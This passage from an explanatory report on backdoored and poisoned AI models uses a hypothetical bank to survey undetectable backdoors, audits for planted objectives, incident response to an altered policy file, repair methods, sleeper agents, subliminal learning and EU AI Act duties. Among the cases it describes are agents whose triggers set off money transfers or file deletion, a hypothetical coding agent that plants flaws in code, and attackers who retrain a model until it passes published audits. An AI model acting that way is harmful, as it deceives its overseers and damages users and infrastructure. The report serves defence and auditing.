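The second result covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that finished commercial models don't fit this description. Other researchers have extended the result to language models by scrambling programs so thoroughly that nobody can work out what they do, but the scrambling is still far too slow to use. The theorem shows that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, so no such test can certify every model as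 clean. It doesn't imply that ordinary attacks are undetectable.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) strengthened the result in one respect. Their backdoor works in networks with many layers, and even unlimited computing power would hardly help the tester, because the honest and altered weights have almost the same distribution. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, any test's advantage in telling the two apart is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 1% when n is 10,000 times m.

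The proof applies only if the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes and the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. Developers normally train the first layer of a language model, so the proof doesn't cover the bank's assistant. The attacker also has less control than in the loan example. His secret key lets him change an input greatly while the output stays almost the same, which could help an altered item pass as the original. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key could manipulate the classifier more effectively than the attacker could with it. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed this out to them.

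An attacker who can only poison labels is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that the training procedure must learn from the poisoned examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked well and resisted this reconstruction.

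This helps mainly after an incident, when the bank has logs of messages that set off the backdoor. An auditor examining a model that has never misbehaved has no such examples. Kaneko also excludes attackers who write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers, so the proof doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank might try to disable any backdoor without first checking whether one exists. It could train the model a little further on clean data, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive this. It could also add random noise to each input to spoil a hidden signature, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how much an attacker changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it.

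*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes the better approach of removing the effects of tampering without first detecting it, just as washing one's hands removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it fails at most 45% of the time. After many attempts with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

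The method defeats a backdoor because the attacker can choose x and y but can't control the random questions that the program receives. The user doesn't need access to the weights. But the method works only because addition has a known structure that lets the user combine answers to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers lie close to a weighted sum, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as small decision trees. They also show that no such method can work for every kind of data.

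The bank might be able to use this for a credit score that is nearly a weighted sum of a customer's details. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for advice about a stolen card, so the bank can't yet use it for the assistant.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

Suppose the audit finds nothing. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the assistant has a planted objective. Let s be the share of planted objectives that the audit finds, and f the share of honest models it wrongly flags. After a clean result, the probability of a planted objective is

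p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If p = 5%, s = 70% and f = 0, then 50 out of 1,000 such models have a planted objective, and the audit finds 35 of them and misses 15. The other 950 models all pass. So 15 of the 965 models that pass, or about 1.6%, have a planted objective.

The next table repeats the calculation for other detection rates, and for a bank that starts with more suspicion.

| Share of planted objectives found | Example | Probability after a clean audit, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
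|---|---|---|---|
| 86.6% | AuditBench's best tool on its easiest models | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| 70% | Anthropic's agent in July 2025 | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| 58% | AuditBench's best tool on all models | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| 22.2% | Average tool on AuditBench's hardest models | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| 0% | Questioning a loyal model without knowing the politician | 5% | 20% |

These figures are uncertain, because seven successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, which would put the first bank's answer between 3.1% and 0.6%. An audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. AuditBench's rates are probably too high for this purpose, because every model had something to find and the agent had ten guesses. With a real model, somebody would have to decide whether any of the ten guesses was true.

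The calculation also assumes that the real attacker resembles the people who planted the test objectives. If the bank gives this assumption a 50% chance of being true, and expects the audit to find nothing if it is false, the detection rate falls from 70% to 35%. The probability after a clean audit is then 3.3%, only modestly lower than 5%.

A second audit helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Two independent audits, each with a 70% detection rate, would together miss 9% of planted objectives and lower the probability to about 0.5%. Two teams that use the same tools would probably miss many of the same objectives, so the bank would do better with a second team that has different methods or more access.

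An attacker can also run published audits on the model before delivering it, and keep training until the model passes. AuditBench's models, agent and evaluation code are public. The bank should therefore keep some of its tests private and measure its auditors' detection rate itself. To do this, a separate group could plant objectives in some copies of the assistant and leave others unchanged, and the auditors would then try to tell them apart.

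## Responding when a standard may have been altered

Suppose the bank uses a separate language model to decide which payments to hold for a fraud check. The model follows a written policy and makes 40,000 decisions a day. One morning, the hash of the policy file no longer matches the signed one. The obvious response is to put the old file back, but doing that first could destroy evidence of who changed it and how. A safer order is:

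1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the altered file, the access records, the decision log and any model that may be affected. Store the copies where the bank's ordinary administrators can't change them.
2. Stop further updates. Pause retraining, automatic changes to the monitor's record of normal behaviour, and the deletion of old backups.
3. Find the last version that the bank can trust on independent grounds.
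4. Trace every model and decision that used a later version.
5. Restore the trusted version.
6. Recheck the system with tests that don't depend on the altered file.

The search for a trusted version may take days, and the system makes about 1,700 decisions an hour, so staff should decide the riskiest payments themselves until the search ends. Copying a small file and its logs takes only minutes, so staff should still do that first, even when they need to act quickly. xAI restored Grok's prompt quickly but never published the altered text, so outsiders still can't check its account.

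### Finding the last good version and everything after it

Yesterday's backup may contain the same edit, and last month's may contain an earlier one that the attacker made as a trial. A signed version history helps unless the signers are under suspicion. In that case, the bank needs other evidence of the original standard, such as a copy held by an outside auditor or board minutes that record what the policy team approved.

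The date of the edit also needs independent support, because someone who controls the storage can change a file's timestamp. Suppose the timestamp dates the change to nine days ago, but the bank's last reliable check was 14 days ago. Without better evidence, all 560,000 decisions made since that check are in scope. If a log that the attacker couldn't edit confirms the timestamp, the number falls to 360,000.

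If each entry in the decision log includes the hash of the policy in use, the bank can find the decisions made under the altered policy with a simple search. It then has to look for anything built from those decisions. Engineers may have used them as training labels, and the monitor may have added nine days of altered behaviour to its record of what is normal.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a 2028 scenario in which a few coding agents write nearly all new software, and a developer discovers that its agent has been planting subtle flaws for nine months. Companies and the government rewrite years of infrastructure because nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code. A record of which model wrote each file would have limited the rewriting, though it couldn't have shown which of the agent's files were safe.

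### Estimating the harm

To find out how many of the 360,000 decisions were wrong, the bank picks 2,000 at random. Reviewers judge them again under the trusted policy, without seeing the original decisions, and reverse 60, or 3%. That implies about 10,800 wrong decisions overall. The standard error is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000) = 0.38 percentage points,

so the 95% range is 3% plus or minus 0.75 points, or roughly 8,100 to 13,500 decisions.

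The edit may not have caused all of these reversals, since reviewers and models make mistakes under any policy. The bank should also re-judge 2,000 decisions from before the edit. If reviewers reverse ten of those (0.5%), the edit accounts for about 2.5% of the later decisions, or 9,000. The range is now about 6,100 to 11,900, wider than before because both samples are subject to chance.

Comparing the two policies may show that the attacker targeted one class of payment. Suppose the edit removed a rule about payments to newly opened accounts, which make up 5% of all payments. The first sample contains only about 100 of them, so the bank takes a second sample from that class alone.

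| Payments | Decisions in scope | Re-judged | Reversed | Estimated wrong decisions (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To new accounts, first sample | 18,000 | 100 | 50 | 9,000 (7,200–10,800) |
| To new accounts, second sample | 18,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 9,000 (8,400–9,600) |
| All others, first sample | 342,000 | 1,900 | 10 | 1,800 (900–3,300) |

The overall error rate is only 3%, but it is 50% among payments to new accounts. The first sample could miss a narrower edit. If the edit affected only 360 payments, there would be a 14% chance that the sample contained none of them, and one or two reversals would look like ordinary mistakes. The bank should re-judge every payment in a class that small.

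The random sample is still necessary, because a language model may apply an edited sentence more widely than its wording suggests. For example, Grok replied to questions about baseball by talking about South Africa.

These estimates don't identify the customers the bank has to compensate. To find them, it can run the restored system on all 360,000 payments and have people examine the around 11,000 where the result changes. That is a large job, but feasible.

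### Why the altered policy can't judge the repair

If the bank tested the repair against the altered policy, a correct repair would look like a new fault. The unrepaired system follows that policy and would score nearly 100%, while a correctly repaired system would depart from it in about 3% of decisions and score about 97%.

The same problem affects anything that staff or software derived from the altered file, including test answers written during the nine days. The monitor is a particular risk because, once its record reflects fewer held payments, it may raise an alarm when the repaired system starts holding more again, and an engineer could respond by undoing the repair. The bank should therefore also restore the monitor's record to its state before the edit.

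The re-judged decisions make a good first test of the repaired system. The bank should add new cases that the repair team hasn't seen, mostly from the affected class. If the system makes no errors on 300 such cases, its error rate on cases like these is probably below 1%. The bank also has to close the route the attacker used to get in, or the attacker may make another edit within days.

### Repairing a trained model

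The payment system recovers as soon as it reads the right policy, but correcting the labels does not repair a model that has already trained on false ones. The bank has several ways to deal with such a model.

| Repair | What the bank needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a clean point | A copy of the model from before the tampering, and data it trusts | Any poison that nobody identified goes back in |
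| Train further | Trusted examples | A backdoor may survive or only stop showing |
| Remove the influence of particular records | A list of the false records | Results vary with the attack |
| Edit the weights | The trigger | Can't be aimed at an unknown backdoor |
| Withdraw the model | An older model, or staff to do the work | Does nothing about past decisions or models trained on its output |

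Retraining is the most dependable repair if the starting point and the data are both clean. When a company has to delete known records for privacy reasons, retraining without them is the gold standard. But Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, note that retraining fails after poisoning if unidentified false records remain, because the new model learns from them again. If an insider had access to the labels from March onward, the bank should start from a February copy and relabel whatever it wants to keep from later months.

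*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of certain records without fully retraining the model. Ideally, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the result is equivalent to a model never trained on them. Actual methods often fall short. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on an image classifier, assuming that the owner had already identified all the poisoned data. One method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of false labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Success against backdoors varied widely with the attack and the setting. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for owners who have found only part of the poisoned data. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method they based it on.

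Exact removal takes little computation if the bank planned for it. If the classifier is made of 1,000 separately trained parts, like the voting system described earlier, the bank needs to retrain only the parts whose training data included false records. Forty false labels would affect at most 40 parts, so the repair would take at most about 4% of the original computation.

### Backdoors that survive further training

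In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive safety training. As Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the backdoors persisted through training to imitate good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have made models better at recognising their triggers. These results suggested that further training was a poor remedy, and newer experiments only partly change that conclusion.

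Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in agents built on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. A trigger such as a city's name made the agent take a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting a file. The researchers then acted as a defender who didn't know the trigger. They planted a second backdoor with a trigger of their own choosing and trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this would also remove the original backdoor.

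Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then removed most of the originals that remained. In 35 of 40 runs, the original trigger then caused the harmful action less than 5% of the time.

Attackers can make this harder by planting several backdoors together. Adding another backdoor then erased only about 36% of the originals, but training the added one away still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. Knowing one of the original triggers gave no clear advantage, since training that backdoor away cleared the others in the same model in 52 of 60 cases. These results all come from one fairly small model, and the researchers didn't design their backdoors to resist removal. They cite 2026 work on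 backdoors built to survive repeated further training. They also found traces of a trigger inside a model whose behaviour had returned to normal, so good behaviour after the repair doesn't prove that no trace of the trigger remains.

If the bank knows the trigger, perhaps from logs of the incident, it can edit the model's weights. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare the model's average internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction, b, associated with the backdoor. Deleting b outright makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests, because b overlaps with the directions involved in refusing them.

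They therefore use u, the part of b at right angles to four refusal directions. If the matrix W determines what a layer adds to the model's internal activity, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/|u|².

Since b·u equals |u|², bᵀW′ is zero, so the layer can no longer add anything in the backdoor's direction. It still adds the same amount along the refusal directions, because u is orthogonal to them. A second adjustment corrects for small changes that build up from layer to layer.

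In Kim and colleagues' comparison of defences, the method had the lowest average attack success rate, with 0% for backdoors that inserted malicious code. It works without the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model. The paper is still under peer review, and it covers only attackers who can add training examples, not those who can alter the training process.

A repair can appear to work only because it has damaged the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two removal methods did not reliably eliminate a backdoor in the layer that turns words into numbers. One seemed to succeed on a Qwen model, but that may be only because it weakened the model's output in general. The bank should therefore measure ordinary performance before and after any repair. For a model that handles fraud or money, the evidence favours withdrawing it at once and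 retraining from a clean checkpoint. Further training and weight edits are better used as stopgaps, or when no clean checkpoint exists.

### Models trained on a compromised model's output

After a model is withdrawn, any models that learned from it remain. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one model (the student) can pick up a trait from another (the teacher) through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher continues sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out any visible reference to cats, train a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and ask it 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is. The student often names cats more frequently than it did before training.

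In that experiment, only the teacher's instructions differ from the original model's, so the same thing could happen after someone edits a prompt or policy. If the bank's assistant wrote training examples for a smaller model during the nine days, restoring the prompt would repair the assistant but not the smaller model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that backdoors can also pass from teacher to student.

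*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. LoRA reduces the resources needed for training by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. If the title's claim is right, students trained by updating all their weights may be at less risk. But the effect also appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them for customers.

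The bank should list every model trained on the affected output and examine those built from the same starting model first. Reading the training examples isn't enough. The bank should also test these student models for both the original trait and related ones, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire related traits as well. For students trained with LoRA, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits from the added weights, without the training data. Retraining an affected student without the suspect output is safer than filtering that output.

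### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, so those duties apply to the payment system only if the Act classifies it as high-risk. Article 15(5), as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, requires such systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve *data poisoning* (manipulation of the training data) and *model poisoning* (manipulation of pre-trained components), according to the text reproduced by another firm, Mishcon de Reya. That passage doesn't mention edited policies, thresholds or answer keys, so a provider could address everything it names and still leave a policy file unprotected. An employee also may not count as a third party.

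These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

*Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Tampering alone isn't enough. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline depends on the harm:

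| Incident | Latest time to report after becoming aware of it |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

Providers must report sooner if they establish a likely causal link before the deadline. They may send an incomplete report first, which suits a case like the bank's, where estimating the harm takes time. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

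Article 73 also supports preserving the evidence first. Until a provider has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article doesn't specify whether this covers restoring an old policy to stop continuing harm. A provider that copies everything and notifies the authorities before restoring the policy would face less legal risk.

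The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the July amendments postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably binds few providers, if any, before December 2027.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate reporting duties. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A break-in that altered a developer's reward model could count as such a breach even before it harmed anyone.

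*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security in response. For certain systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying model, the amended AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents needed to check its compliance.
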